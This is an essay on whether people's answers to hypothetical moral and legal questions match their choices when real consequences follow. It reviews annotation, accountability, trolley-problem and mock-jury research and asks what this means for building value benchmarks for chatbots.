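Benchmark teams can't usually offer a month's income, but they can easily tell annotators what the work is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of doing this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India, who didn't know they were in an experiment, to mark cells in medical images. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image and less for each further one, down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

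One group learned that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells, and were thanked for it. A second group did the same job without being told its purpose, and the cells were called "objects of interest". A third group also wasn't told the purpose, and had to acknowledge that nobody would record their labels.

| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
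|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Their labels would be thrown away | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

People who knew the purpose did more work, but they were not significantly more accurate than the group given no purpose. Knowing that the labels would be thrown away did not significantly change how much work people did, but it lowered their accuracy by about 4 percentage points if each worker counts equally and 7 if each image does. The real drop may be larger, since more people in this group quit before labelling anything, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that the quitters would have been careless.

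This drop may be an effect of lost accountability, so it is not clear evidence that people take less care when their answers have no consequences. A worker whose labels will be discarded also knows that nobody will check them, whereas employers on Mechanical Turk can normally penalise bad work. Chandler and Kapelner attribute the drop to the lack of checking. Their explanation fits with another of their results, that the third group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did. A benchmark annotator is in a different position, because the researchers keep her answer and may check it even if nobody ever acts on it.

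Accuracy was 14 points lower once people had labelled more than ten images, though this may be because the careless workers were the ones who kept going. A team that uses a worthy purpose to persuade annotators to complete more items could get more answers of lower quality.

Chandler and Kapelner based their design on a 2008 laboratory experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, and the results agree where the two are comparable. They point out that anyone could repeat their experiment by rerunning the code, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. Their measure of quality depends on each cell having a true centre, and a question about keeping a secret has no obvious counterpart to that.

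### Having to explain yourself

Accountability doesn't need a real outcome, because people can expect to defend an answer that will never change anything. It has also been easier to study on political questions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to explain their views to another participant, whose politics they either didn't know or knew to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others afterwards.

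The researchers scored each person's written thoughts from 1 to 7 on how far the writer recognised and connected different sides of the issue. Writing only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while weighing disgust at certain crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

Accountability had three quite different effects:

- *Balanced thinking.* People who wrote their thoughts first, for a listener whose views they didn't know, scored 2.05 on average, compared with 1.56 for people who answered anonymously.
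- *Conformity.* People who wrote their thoughts first and knew the listener's politics moved towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher means more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when they answered anonymously.
- *Defensiveness.* People who marked their position first and then wrote their thoughts became more one-sided if they had to explain themselves. With a listener whose views they didn't know, they scored 1.39, compared with 1.64 for anonymous participants.

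Even the most balanced group was near the bottom of the scale, so expecting a conversation made people only somewhat less one-sided. The conformity largely disappeared among people who took a position before writing down their thoughts, and it shrank when the researchers took account of what people had written. Tetlock and colleagues infer that participants had tried to see the issue as the listener would. Some apparent conformity in a group may therefore be people taking one another's perspective seriously, which is part of the purpose of deliberation.

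A decade later, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Summarizing this line of work for Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

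It also matters whether people have to justify how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability has made people search for information more thoroughly and put less additional money into failing investments. They also doubt how far these results carry over to real organisations, because participants in the experiments usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators favoured, whereas employees often do and can follow them. In a simulated meeting of advertising staff described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information that their key constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

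In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who had to answer for both their process and the outcome were more accurate than people who answered for process alone. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a judgment that a chatbot should keep a secret can't, so a benchmark team can only really ask annotators to account for their process.

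Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that raising the importance of a judgment made people more overconfident, while holding them accountable for explaining it reduced their overconfidence.

### What an online discussion already provides

Suppose five strangers meet on a video call to discuss whether the chatbot should tell the brother. They know they will have to give reasons, and they don't yet know what the others think. Tetlock and colleagues found the most balanced thinking under roughly these conditions, which don't require a regulator or a company to be waiting for the result.

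The conditions get worse as the session goes on. Once two people have spoken, the other three know where part of their audience stands, and by item 23 they can probably guess one another's answers. They are then more like the participants who knew their listener's politics and shifted towards those views. Starting each item with a show of hands could cause the other problem, because people may spend the discussion defending their vote. A confidential first rating, as in a deliberative poll, is probably safer, because in the 1989 experiment taking a position first didn't make people's thinking more one-sided when they were anonymous.

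A written notice that others will assess their judgment may not be enough to make people feel accountable. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes three experiments on an invented case in which the head of a bankrupt organisation was suspected of mismanagement. In the first two, with 86 students and 77 regulators, some participants read such a notice. It had no effect, apparently because many overlooked or ignored it. In the third, some of the 85 judges and other legal professionals expected to explain their judgment face to face to peers and professors. They spent longer on the case, recalled more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it than the others.

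The participants in the third experiment knew that no real person's fate depended on them, so a fictional case can produce more careful work if the conversation about it is real. But paid strangers using invented names in a text chat may have much less reason than judges to care what their peers think of their reasoning, and they may not respect one another enough for Tetlock's conditions to hold. The evidence also comes from people preparing for a conversation, so it doesn't show how well five people think once they are having one.

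*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports that accountability has many desirable effects on decisions. But the most common finding is that people take longer to decide, which is another reason for caution about how much accountability improves decisions. Taking longer is a sign of effort, but people can spend more time on an answer and still be as wrong as before, as the students in Nairobi showed.

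### Better judgment without a right answer

Most of these experiments could measure quality because the tasks had right answers, which many value questions lack. Researchers who study regulators have a similar problem when the evidence and the rules are ambiguous, so they assess how people reach a judgment instead.

Some of this is easy to check, because even a moral question contains facts. An annotator who forgets that the woman asked for privacy, or that her brother shares the account, has judged a different case, whatever conclusion they reach. Recall was one of the things that improved when jurors believed a case was real.

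Another test is whether irrelevant features change the answer. In the first two experiments on the bankrupt organisation, everyone read the same 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating. Both students and regulators thought the head more likely to be guilty when they read the incriminating half last. We can tell that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the verdict without knowing whether he was guilty. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items, which is the same kind of test.

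The number of sides of an issue someone considers is a less certain sign of quality. Tetlock and colleagues scored the structure of people's thoughts rather than their conclusions, so a person could score highly while defending almost any position. A short, one-sided answer can be right, and someone who finds two sides to slavery hasn't reasoned better than someone who doesn't. Expecting to explain themselves improved the legal professionals' recall but had no significant effect on whether they weighed the evidence in connected prose or just listed points. The measure of weighing was crude and the sample small, but the result leaves open whether people who remember more of a case also weigh it better.

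The results from Nairobi suggest that extra effort is most likely to help with value questions when an annotator's first answer overlooks something in the scenario. A second reading may be enough to correct it, much as adding up the prices corrects the answer about the bat and ball. If she has all the facts but is torn between the woman's privacy and her safety, more time may only lead her to repeat the same reasoning. She may need a consideration that hasn't occurred to her, such as what happens to people who stop confiding in anyone because they expect to be reported. Another member of the group could raise it whether or not anyone will act on the answer.

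## Do people decide moral dilemmas differently when someone bears the result?

Even if real consequences don't improve people's thinking, they could still change what people choose. The payment experiments can't show whether this happens with moral questions, because the participants were also deciding about their own money. Psychologists have avoided this difficulty by staging real versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The *utilitarian* choice is to pull the lever, which keeps the total harm as low as possible, while the *deontological* choice is to leave it alone, following a duty not to harm the one person yourself.

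### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice instead of people and an electric shock instead of death. They first gave 208 students ten hypothetical dilemmas online. The students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the few for the many, and separately how appropriate it would be to refuse. They also filled in questionnaires on traits such as empathy and psychopathy, which earlier research had linked to how people answer such dilemmas.

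One or two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. An experimenter told them that they would face a real ethical decision, that the study wasn't about obedience, and that they could leave at any point and still get full course credit. A shock machine was wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but students learned this only afterwards. Fifteen of the 208 students didn't turn up and one withdrew on seeing the set-up, which left 192.

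Another 83 students from the same pool answered the battery and then read a description of the same scene. Of these, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), though a rough calculation from the percentages suggests it could be anywhere from 7 to 29 percentage points.

The usual theory of trolley dilemmas predicts the opposite. It attributes refusals to emotion and utilitarian choices to calculation, so live animals in the room should have made more people refuse. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people who have never been in such a situation may misjudge what they would do, or that their hypothetical answers may be partly virtue signalling. On the second explanation, the answers are expressive, since refusing to hurt a mouse sounds kind and no other mice suffer for it in a written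 scenario. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) suggests a simpler possibility, that the real setting lowers people's threshold for acting without changing how they reason.

In the written version, students who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate in the battery had higher odds of saying they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation). In the laboratory, the battery did not significantly predict whether students pressed it (odds ratio 1.35). None of the personality traits predicted the real choice either. But students who had given more utilitarian answers in the battery pressed the button faster, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

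Many students weren't sure that the shocks were real. Students on average put the chance that no animal would be shocked at 55%, though only 12 were certain of it. The results were much the same without those 12, and students' level of doubt made no detectable difference. This fits the vote on baseball tickets, in which people gave about the same answers when the vote had a 20% chance of taking effect as when it was certain to.

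The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to consequences. Students in the laboratory had 20 seconds to decide, with an experimenter behind them. The other group answered right after the battery, which alone could have made their answers more consistent with it.

### The dispute over prediction

The finding that hypothetical answers did not predict behaviour drew four published commentaries. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that two associations may be equally strong even when only one is significant. They compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference in how well the battery predicted choices (p = 0.32). The study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

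In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets conceded that the study was too small for this comparison. They stood by the result from the laboratory group, which they said had a 97% chance of revealing an association as strong as the one in the written version. This is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The odds ratio of 1.35 and its test statistic imply a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7, so the result is compatible both with no association and with the written version's odds ratio of 2.14.

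Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting each student's rating of refusal from their rating of sacrifice. This score came closer to predicting the real choices, though the evidence is weak either way (odds ratio 1.56, p-value 0.077). Bostyn and Roets objected that the score treats someone who approves of both options like someone who approves of neither, and that their original analysis had already included both ratings.

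Plunkett and Greene also objected more broadly that trolley dilemmas are for comparing cases, not people. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Researchers could learn about moral thinking from this contrast even if everyone gave the same answers. Plunkett and Greene likened demanding that dilemmas predict individual behaviour to criticising an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. Bostyn and Roets replied that differences between people are also worth studying, and that their comparison of the real and written versions was itself a contrast between cases.

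### A shift in the other direction

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019), Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed to an earlier experiment of theirs that had the opposite result. Five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal, and participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Fewer participants clicked the switch in the real version than said they would in the hypothetical one.

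| Choice | Said they would act | Acted when it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse instead of five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal instead of five, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal instead of five, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets argue that the two situations differ too much to compare directly. The researchers were donating the meals, so every outcome left the children with more food than they would have had without the experiment. The participants also never saw the children, who lost their meals weeks later on another continent. These differences may explain the reversal, but they also mean that nobody can correct hypothetical answers by adding a fixed number of points. A benchmark team would need to know which way answers shift for each kind of question.

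Colman and colleagues also criticised the deception. They argued that the classic obedience experiments with fake shocks are so well known that students may have guessed the truth, and that students' discomfort doesn't prove they believed the shocks were real. Bostyn and Roets replied that they had also asked students directly whether they believed this, and that the answers didn't change the results.

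### Real shocks for people

A later study used human volunteers and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues let 794 people across two experiments choose who would receive a painful but safe shock. The possible victims were working with the researchers.

In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes an experiment in which participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout when the attack would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get an electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third by walking up to that person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

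This time, hypothetical answers did predict real choices. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues call the relation moderate, though Bostyn's essay describes it as "only very modest". The first experiment varied how close participants were to the possible victims and the second varied the victims' gender, but neither variation had a significant effect on the choices.

Participants then watched the shocks and made the decision again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that people's first choices didn't help predict their second. (This is compatible with only a third switching, because if 80% of people choose one option each time and the two choices are unrelated, 32% will switch.) Since one real choice didn't predict another by the same person, we shouldn't expect a hypothetical answer to predict a real choice very well. But the second decision was a slightly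 different moral question, because some of the volunteers had already suffered.

The participants' reasons went well beyond counting victims or refusing to do harm. One felt that the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the other two had each other. Another didn't want to be responsible for who got hurt and left it to fate. A benchmark item that offers only "shock one" or "shock two" records none of these reasons. It also treats each answer as independent, though many of these participants cared about what had happened the time before.

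### Dollars on the tracks

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) used money instead of pain. The 301 participants had all answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. In the new study, each started with a $1 bonus, and the trolley threatened other participants' bonuses. The 15 scenarios covered every combination of zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track, except zero on both. Dickinson carried out a random selection of the choices. The person deciding always kept their own dollar, so they had no personal stake.

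Some of the old answers predicted the new choices:

- People who had always kept deaths to a minimum in the hypothetical dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to keep the loss of bonuses to a minimum every time.
- People who had let more people die at least once by not pulling the lever were 18 points more likely to let more bonuses go the same way, although this estimate is less certain.
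- People who had pulled the lever when it didn't reduce the number of deaths were not clearly more likely to do the equivalent with bonuses.

Any relation that lasts four or five years is notable. But the 13-point figure includes scenarios with no dilemma, such as those with five bonuses on the main track and none on the side track, where pulling the lever saves five dollars at no one's expense. In the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, where saving some people's money meant destroying someone else's, the difference shrank to 7 points and was not significant by a standard two-sided test, so the old answers may partly have predicted who would read carefully.

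Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test suggest that careful reading isn't the whole explanation. Higher scorers were less likely than lower scorers to be consistently utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely when the bonuses were real. Traits such as psychopathy and sadism had predicted hypothetical choices that Dickinson classed as immoral, but they didn't predict more such choices with real money. In the mouse experiment, too, traits linked to hypothetical answers didn't predict real choices.

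Dickinson acknowledges that a dollar is a low stake. Losing a bonus is also more like losing a meal than receiving a shock, because the experiment itself provided the benefit that was taken away. The earlier dilemmas concerned lives, so the study can't show how far the average answer would move if the same choice became real. Still, this study and the human shock study together make it hard to defend the strongest reading of the mouse experiment, that hypothetical answers reveal nothing about behaviour. Dickinson describes the results with mice as mixed, citing both the criticism and a 2025 replication by Bostyn and others.

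### Which discrepancies damage a group verdict?

Hypothetical and real answers can differ in three ways, which don't all matter equally for a value reference. A *shift in the average* means a different share of the group chooses an option when it is real. A *failure to predict individuals* means a person's hypothetical answer doesn't indicate what that person will choose when the choice is real. A *change in ranking* means the items with the most support differ between the hypothetical and real versions.

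Most of the argument about the mice concerned mismatches between individuals' hypothetical and real choices, but these matter least for a reference built from group verdicts. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators say that the chatbot should keep the woman's secret about her medication, and 70 would also say so if their answer counted, but each person's two answers are unrelated. On average, 49 people would choose secrecy both times and 42 would change their minds, 21 in each direction, so the group's verdict would stay the same. The mismatch would matter if a team used the answers to build a separate reference for each person, or to choose which annotators to trust.

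The damage from a shift in the average depends on how the team scores the model. If the label is the majority answer, a shift matters only when it crosses 50%. Support in the mouse dilemma rose from 66% to 84%, so the label would stay the same. Among Chinese participants in the meals study, support fell from 73% to 49%, which would narrowly reverse the label. If the odds of support rose by the same factor for every item as they did for the mice, the label would change for items with between 27% and 50% support in the hypothetical version. Those are often the contested questions a team would most want to get right. If the team instead scores a model on how closely it matches the percentages, every shift counts, and a model that perfectly reproduced the hypothetical answers about the mice would be 18 points off the real decisions.

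If real consequences add about 15 points to every item, the items stay in the same order. A benchmark can then still measure whether a model ranks the actions by acceptability as people do, and a few items with real consequences might be enough to estimate the correction. Something like this would follow from the threshold explanation of the mouse result. A change in the order would be much worse because no single correction could fix it, and a model would get credit for matching a ranking that people abandon when the actions are real.

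None of these experiments compares the ranking of a varied set of items in hypothetical and real form. The mouse experiment has only one dilemma in both forms. There are hints that some contrasts between items may shrink when the consequences are real. Physical closeness, one of the differences between pushing a man off a footbridge and pulling a lever, did not significantly affect who received a real shock. Colman and colleagues also tested a footbridge version of the meals dilemma, in which participants could save five children's meals by dragging a photo of the single child into the way. Participants were not significantly less willing to do this than to click the switch. Both tests could easily have missed small effects, and dragging a photo is very different from pushing a man. But if the contrast between cases did disappear, it would undermine both the use of dilemmas that Plunkett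 and Greene defend and a benchmark's ranking.

### Judging what is right and choosing what to do

The footbridge version of the meals dilemma also shows that people's moral judgments can differ from their actions. Significantly fewer participants considered it permissible to drag the photo than to click the switch, but there was no significant difference in what people did. Both the judgments and the actions concerned real meals, so a difference in consequences can't explain the gap. Colman and colleagues suggest that people consider more than permissibility when they act.

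The mouse experiment combines these two differences. The battery measured how appropriate students thought a sacrifice would be, the written version measured what they said they would do, and the laboratory version measured what they did. If battery answers only weakly predict laboratory behaviour, the cause could therefore be the shift from judging to acting as well as the presence of live mice. Colman and colleagues criticise Bostyn and colleagues for never asking the students in the laboratory whether pressing the button was right.

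Many benchmark items ask only for a judgment, such as whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to tell the brother about the medication. A person who judges that it isn't, but would tell him if he were crying on the phone, hasn't necessarily given a wrong answer. She may be acting against her own judgment, or responding to something in the real situation that the item left out. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer a good defence of hypothetical dilemmas for items like this. They argue that the dilemmas show what people believe their community's moral rules are, what they think the rules should be and how they judge others, even if they don't show what people would do themselves. Annotators who assess a chatbot are likewise judging conduct other than their own.

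This defence leaves open whether real consequences change people's judgments. Observers often judge people harshly for sacrificing one person to save several, but Białek and colleagues note that the observers would probably do the same. A value reference made from observers' judgments might then hold a model to a standard that the observers wouldn't meet. Colman and colleagues report more direct evidence from an experiment in which quiz participants could lose their winnings. People's moral judgments about the real case differed from their judgments about a hypothetical version. There is much less evidence that judgments change than that actions do, but we can't assume judgments stay the same.

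The participants in these studies also decided alone, and discussion could shift hypothetical answers in either direction. If people say they wouldn't shock the mouse because refusing sounds kind, an audience gives them more reason to say so. If they say it because they can't imagine watching the other five suffer, another member of the group could describe it and change their minds.

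## Do deliberating groups reach different verdicts when the verdict counts?

The people in the trolley experiments decided alone, but a deliberated value reference records what people conclude after talking to each other. Juries offer the closest comparison between groups whose decisions count and groups whose decisions are hypothetical, because researchers can have both hear the same evidence, apply the same legal rule and try to agree on a verdict.

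American courts have often refused to rely on mock juries, partly because nothing depends on their verdicts. In 1986, the Supreme Court discounted several simulations of death-penalty juries, objecting among other things that the participants weren't deciding "the fate of an actual capital defendant". Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, looked for evidence on whether real consequences change juries' verdicts. Researchers can test this by falsely telling mock jurors that their verdict will count, or by having a mock jury sit through a real trial. Bornstein and McCabe found only five studies that had directly compared real and hypothetical verdicts, the latest from 1986.

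Researchers know much more about the effects of realism than about the effects of real consequences. *Comparing Legal Factfinders* (MacCoun, 2005) cites a review of 20 years of mock-jury research, which found that it made little difference whether the trial was presented on paper or on video, or whether the jurors were students. But those studies compared one hypothetical trial with another, so they can't show what happens when the verdict counts.

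### Mock juries at real trials

In 1974, Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel reported on an experiment at a federal court in Illinois. Three juries heard each of ten criminal trials. The first was the real jury, and the second was a random sample of people called for jury service. The third consisted of people whom the prosecution or defence had removed from the real jury without having to give a reason. All three attended the whole trial, received the normal juror's fee and deliberated in separate rooms. The mock jurors knew that their verdicts wouldn't affect the defendant.

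The mock juries tended to convict more often than the real ones. Perhaps people want stronger proof before they send someone to prison than before they say they would. But lawyers had also removed jurors from the real juries and not from the mock ones, and the experiment was designed to study the effect of that selection. If defence lawyers were better than prosecutors at removing hostile jurors, the real juries would have been more lenient even if their verdicts had no consequences.

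Ten trials are also very few, because two juries can disagree about a case for reasons unrelated to the stakes. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* describes an Oxford study in which mock juries chosen from the electoral roll watched 30 real trials and disagreed with the real jury in a quarter of them. Two juries with identical stakes would disagree about as often if each had an 85% chance of reaching the more likely verdict in its case. At that rate, ten trials would produce two or three disagreements. If there were three, the mock jury would be harsher in all three one time in eight by chance alone.

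Mock juries at real trials also let researchers watch the deliberation, which they can rarely do with real juries. In *What's Happening in the Jury Room?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2013) analysed videotaped deliberations by mock juries in 18 Korean cases. They judged the overall quality to be good, but found that jurors tended to state their positions before fully discussing the issues and often made arguments that weren't based on the evidence. Real Korean juries may well do the same, so we can't attribute these habits to the lack of consequences.

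### Students who thought the case was real

The other four studies took place at universities, where researchers could assign people to a hypothetical version of a case or to one they were falsely told was real.

Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, ran three experiments about a student accused of stealing an exam and passing on the questions. Some participants believed their judgment would decide what happened to the student, while others thought they were in a study of jury decisions. In all three experiments, people who thought the case was real gave more guilty verdicts, the opposite of what happened in Illinois. In the experiment that tested memory, they also remembered more of the evidence. The student's character influenced verdicts only among people who knew the case was hypothetical, but it influenced the punishments both groups recommended.

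Participants in these experiments did not deliberate. They were earning credit in a psychology course, and Wilson and Donnerstein reported no check on whether they believed the story. Disbelief can't easily explain the result, although critics have emphasized the lack of a check. Participants who didn't believe the story would probably have answered more like the hypothetical group, which would have made the difference smaller.

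Kaplan and Krupa (1986) thought the seriousness of the case might explain the contradiction with Illinois, where convictions could have much worse consequences for the defendant. They asked students to judge a fellow student accused of cheating on an exam they had all taken. They varied the strength of the evidence, the severity of the penalty, and whether the students or an authority would choose the punishment. Believing the case was real made students more likely to convict, but only when the evidence was weak and they controlled the punishment. This happened whether the possible penalties were mild or severe, so seriousness didn't explain the contradiction.

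Kaplan and Krupa attributed this to the jurors' personal involvement, because a cheat who went unpunished would have avoided an exam that the rest of them had to take. If so, the "real" condition added a personal stake as well as influence over the outcome. This study also had no group discussion. Only three participants showed that they had seen through the deception, but Bornstein and McCabe note that the researchers may have asked only for general comments, so others could have gone undetected.

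Suggs and Berman (1979) studied a weaker kind of influence, closer to that of an advisory assembly. They told some students that a department chair was dealing with a plagiarism case and would carefully consider their opinions, but might not follow them. They presented the case to other students as hypothetical. The average penalty was about the same in both groups, but testimony in the accused student's favour led to milder penalties only among those who thought their answers might have an effect.

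These students also answered individually. Only 30% had no doubt that the case was real, and 64% doubted that their opinions would have any impact. Perhaps a small chance of influence was enough to make them take the testimony seriously, but we can't tell from the study how small.

Kerr, Nerenz and Herrick (1979), in *Role Playing and the Study of Jury Behavior*, did the most to make a false case convincing, and theirs was the only laboratory experiment in which groups deliberated. They told some participants that a student at a nearby campus was charged with destroying university property, and that the hearing had been moved because of publicity. A man in a coat and tie, introduced as the co-chairman of the disciplinary committee, reminded them how important their task was. An actor posing as a fellow participant said that she had read about the case and was excused from the jury. The mock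 jurors, by contrast, knew that their decision would have no effect.

The deception seems to have worked. Only seven of the 108 "real" jurors expressed suspicion or confusion, and those seven said they had treated the case as genuine because it might have been. The "real" jurors also thought their decision mattered more to the defendant than the mock jurors did. Yet Kerr and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in individual verdicts, group verdicts or recommended sentences. They also found no significant difference in how long groups deliberated or how they turned their members' initial votes into a verdict.

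This is reassuring, but 108 people make only nine juries of 12, or 18 juries of six, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference between groups. The groups also had to finish within 45 minutes, which limits what we can learn from the result on deliberation time. Zander (2026), in *What the Crown Court Study tells…*, reports that about 38% of jurors surveyed in England and Wales in 1992 had deliberated for two hours or more. Without a time limit, a lone dissenter might hold out on a real jury but give in on a mock one so that everyone could go home.

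| Study | Case | Result when the case was real, or people thought so | Did groups deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Zeisel | Ten criminal trials | Fewer convictions | Yes |
| Wilson and Donnerstein | Stolen exam | More guilty verdicts | No |
| Kerr and colleagues | Damage to university property | No significant difference | Yes |
| Suggs and Berman | Plagiarism | Same average penalty, but favourable testimony had more effect | No |
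| Kaplan and Krupa | Cheating on an exam the jurors had taken | More guilty verdicts if the evidence was weak and jurors chose the punishment | No |

Only two of the five studies had groups deliberate, and their results differ. The other three measured individuals' leanings, which usually determine a group's verdict. According to a review that Bornstein and McCabe cite, deliberation overturns the initial majority in about one trial in ten.

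Because the majority usually wins, a group can turn a small change in individual opinions into a larger change in verdicts. Suppose real consequences raise the share of people who favour conviction from 45% to 55%. The share of randomly drawn 12-person juries that start with a majority for conviction then rises from 26% to 53%. Experiments on individuals could therefore understate the effect on groups. They could also overstate it if real consequences mainly help people remember the evidence, because one attentive member can remind the others.

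The experiments with students weakly suggest that real consequences affect how people use evidence more reliably than they affect leniency. People who thought the case was real remembered more of the evidence in one study and responded more to favourable testimony in another. They were also less influenced by the accused student's character when judging guilt. This fits a well-known theory of persuasion that motivated people pay more attention to the quality of arguments and less to superficial cues. But MacCoun doubts that the theory implies a difference between real and mock juries, because mock trials are engaging enough that even less motivated participants respond to the quality of the arguments.

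### How mock jurors talk and what they believe

Two juries can reach the same verdict through very different discussions. *On the "Mockness" of Mock Juries* (2019) therefore compares the conversations, using transcripts of two real and four mock deliberations. The JD Supra article *Trust your mock trial to a point* describes mock juries as typically comparable to real ones in how they take turns, draw on their own experience and interpret the legal rules. But people may take turns in much the same way whether or not anything depends on the conversation. Six transcripts are also too few to show whether, for example, real jurors are somewhat more willing to change their minds.

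British researchers have been arguing about whether mock jurors hold the same beliefs about rape as real ones, particularly *rape myths*, which are false beliefs such as that a genuine victim would have injuries. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2021), in *Why the Jury Is, and Should Still be, Out on Rape Deliberation*, summarise mock-jury studies, including their own, in which jurors often expressed such beliefs. In a Scottish study, 32 mock juries watched and discussed a rape trial, and in 19 of them someone suggested that false allegations were common.

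Cheryl Thomas, who had exceptional access to real jurors, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In 2018 and 2019, she surveyed 771 jurors from 65 juries in England and Wales just after their verdicts. Only 3% agreed that a rape probably hadn't happened if the victim had no bruises or marks. Daly, Smith and colleagues, in *Myths about Myths?*, quote her conclusion that volunteers in mock juries "can never" replicate the views and decisions of real jurors. Thomas argues that volunteers want to take part, whereas 87% of real jurors would rather not have been called.

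Chalmers and colleagues reply that their volunteers were eligible for jury service. They also cite evidence that people who volunteer for research on sexual behaviour tend to have less traditional views, which should make rape myths less common in mock juries. People who have just given a verdict in an official setting may also be reluctant to admit to prejudice. Some of Thomas's own figures are less reassuring, since 43% of jurors expected a rape victim to be very emotional when giving evidence.

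This dispute can't settle whether consequences matter. The real jurors had just made a decision that counted, but nothing depended on their survey answers. Some had also served on trials unrelated to sexual offences. The survey covered general statements, whereas the mock juries discussed a particular case. Daly and colleagues point out that people often reject a rape myth in a questionnaire and then use the same idea in deliberation, which could explain the gap between the two sets of findings even if consequences made no difference. The same problem could affect benchmark items about general principles, because people who endorse a principle may not apply it when they discuss a case.

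### Does a group's shift survive a real risk?

Group discussion can change people's judgments even when nothing is at stake. In the 1960s, psychologists asked people to advise invented characters facing a risky choice, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a company that might fail. Participants gave the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend taking the risk, then discussed the case in a group. Afterwards, they often accepted worse odds. Later experiments found dilemmas in which discussion made people more cautious, and groups generally moved further in the direction they already favoured.

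If the shift happened only because the engineer was invented, discussing a benchmark item could produce a shift that wouldn't occur in a real decision. There is little direct evidence against this. Bornstein and McCabe list an experiment by Spector and colleagues (1976) on group shifts under real and hypothetical risk among studies in which making the consequences real had no effect on risk-taking. So the shift doesn't seem to depend on the risk being imaginary, but one experiment isn't enough to show that it would be the same size when a group had a lot to lose.

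Some experiments on individuals found that people took more risks when the consequences were real, some found that they took fewer, and others found no difference. Kühberger and colleagues (2002) also tested whether real payoffs change the effect of wording. In the classic example of this effect, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble.

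Kühberger and colleagues asked people to choose between a certain payoff and a gamble, with small or large sums and real or hypothetical payment. People chose the certain option more often when the sums were large, and the wording of the choice affected them only then. Whether the payment was real made no detectable difference. By analogy, a benchmark item about a threat to someone's life might make people cautious even though no life depends on their answer. But people who gamble mostly bear the results themselves, while jurors and annotators judge what should happen to others.

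### Which way would a verdict move?

A simple calculation helps to explain why the jury studies could point in different directions. Let *a* be the harm of convicting an innocent person and *b* the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a juror thinks the defendant is guilty with probability *g*, convicting has an expected harm of (1 − *g*) × *a*, and acquitting has an expected harm of *g* × *b*. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should convict if

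*g* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

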